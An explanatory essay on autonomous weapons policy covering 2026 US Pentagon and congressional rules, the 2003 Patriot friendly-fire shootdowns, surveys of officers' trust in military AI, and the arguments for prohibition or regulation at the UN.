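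On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual revision could help the rules keep up with new technology. Gallego feared that such a quick rewrite would shorten testing and lead to more deaths from friendly fire, and that an enemy might provoke an accident to turn an American ally against hosting US forces.

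In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require ways to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. It would also forbid autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the funding for the office that has to test these weapons.

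A record of near misses would be especially useful, because armed forces have nothing like Waymo's published mileage. Most weapons spend little time in combat, and conditions differ from one war to the next. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, not all of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 300. But without monitoring, the people running a project would have no way to learn that one of their assumptions had failed.

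### The Patriot shootings

A largely automatic weapon can fail even when people supervise it and it isn't meant to attack people, as the Patriot air-defence system did in 2003. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

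The battery that hit the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on a radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the software's criteria for such missiles covered weapons from all over the world, a much broader range than the Iraqi threat. The aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal communications, so the crew couldn't easily check with others. They believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little attention to false alarms.

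The evidence conflicted, much as in the sensor example. The speed and course fitted a missile, but a friendly aircraft was at least as likely near a friendly base. The crew couldn't treat holding fire as a safe stop, because if the software was right, waiting would kill them.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a different failure in the Hornet case. The system reported a ballistic missile that wasn't there, and an officer ordered the launchers to a state of readiness. That order would have been sensible in another mode, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired, with fatal results.

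The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, three million chances would produce about three errors on average, and a test programme might well never have found an error that rare.

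Patriot had also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully. The board recommended giving crews more control, with better displays and training, and giving units better ways to identify aircraft. It didn't recommend giving up automatic defence. That conclusion fits the evidence, but a crew with one minute to act and no communications needed better information more than additional controls.

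### A survey of American officers

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but American officers don't automatically trust autonomous weapons. *Trust but verify: U.S. troops, artificial intelligence, and an uneasy partnership* (Paul Lushenko, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with senior officers at the Army and Navy War Colleges. The officers read about a fictional military technology in a hypothetical war with a major power, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

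Lushenko gave each officer nine scenarios and randomly varied nine attributes, including how autonomous the technology was, whether it killed, how precise it was, how many civilians died, and who regulated it. Because the other attributes varied randomly, he could isolate the effect of, say, human supervision on trust by comparing the average ratings of scenarios with and without it.

Officers trusted the technology more if it was non-lethal, precise and under human supervision. Their trust fell sharply if it carried out lethal strikes autonomously. They also trusted it more if it protected civilians and friendly forces, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. They still wanted oversight in scenarios where China or Russia was adopting similar technology.

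One officer wanted more than 95% precision from a strike system that left no human to hold accountable. At 95%, five of every 100 things the weapon identified as targets would be something else. An aviation authority would reject that figure, but it may be better than soldiers achieve in some kinds of fighting. It is hard to judge the figure without knowing what the five misidentified things are.

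In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept misidentified targets if it helped the mission. He doesn't attribute this to misplaced optimism. If the difference lasts, future commanders may accept weapons that current commanders would refuse.

The design is good for finding out what changes people's ratings, but the samples limit the conclusions. Nearly 100 officers produced over 800 ratings, and the nine ratings from one officer aren't independent of each other. Lushenko calls the group a convenience sample that doesn't represent the armed forces. The officers also judged descriptions that told them how precise the weapon was. A commander in the field has to work out whether a weapon that was precise in tests will be precise in a particular town, and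 the survey doesn't show how well officers do that.

### Prohibition or permitted use

One argument for prohibiting autonomous weapons is that their effects are hard to predict and limit. In Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the Red Cross warns that this makes it hard to comply with rules that protect civilians. The person who activates the weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. The law also requires attackers to avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and whether harm is disproportionate depends on the target's value at that moment and on who else is there. A weapon can correctly recognise a tank and still have no basis for determining whether destroying it would justify killing the civilians sheltering behind it.

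Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warns of algorithmic bias and the loss of accountability. The UN human rights office fears that criminals and armed groups will get hold of weapons that target people. Even a weapon that works perfectly could be used to carry out a massacre. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) similarly objects that American, British and Australian military documents on trust concentrate on making the weapons trustworthy and leave out whom they will be used against and for what purpose.

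In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them, because close combat requires judging people's intentions. For example, a soldier may have to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

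Ramos's example also helps the other side, because an experienced leader with excellent information made the wrong decision. He thinks a machine that flagged contradictions might have prevented it. But the machine couldn't have done what he did next, which was to tell his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His story therefore supports the moral argument for human control better than the practical one.

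Supporters of allowing autonomous weapons argue mainly from speed, competition and the quality of human decisions. People may be too slow to stop a missile or a swarm of drones. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an American targeting manual revised in April 2026 says faster warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The manual also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

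People can also die while commanders wait for better evidence. Under a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, American commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo allows temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and calls for legal reviews of weapons within ten days of the necessary information arriving (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The reasoning resembles the argument for releasing robotaxis early, and it is stronger for a device that jams a drone's radio over an empty field than for one that shoots near an airport. A temporary approval helps only if someone collects the results before it becomes permanent.

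Many participants in the debate want to prohibit some weapons and restrict others. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Ramos accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse the sensors. This division fits the evidence fairly well, because it permits autonomy where the surroundings are simple and inaction is most dangerous. But it would also permit Patriot, which targeted missiles in the air and still killed three airmen when it encountered something its settings had not allowed for. Restrictions on permitted weapons therefore have to cover where and when crews may use automatic modes, and what they must know about friendly traffic.

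States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 under the UN convention that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but didn't agree that it would be legally binding. The experts will make recommendations on that, so a binding treaty remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

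The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits and that the United States didn't support binding rules. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so either state could block a treaty there again in 2028. The 163 states could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines, but it wouldn't bind countries that didn't join.
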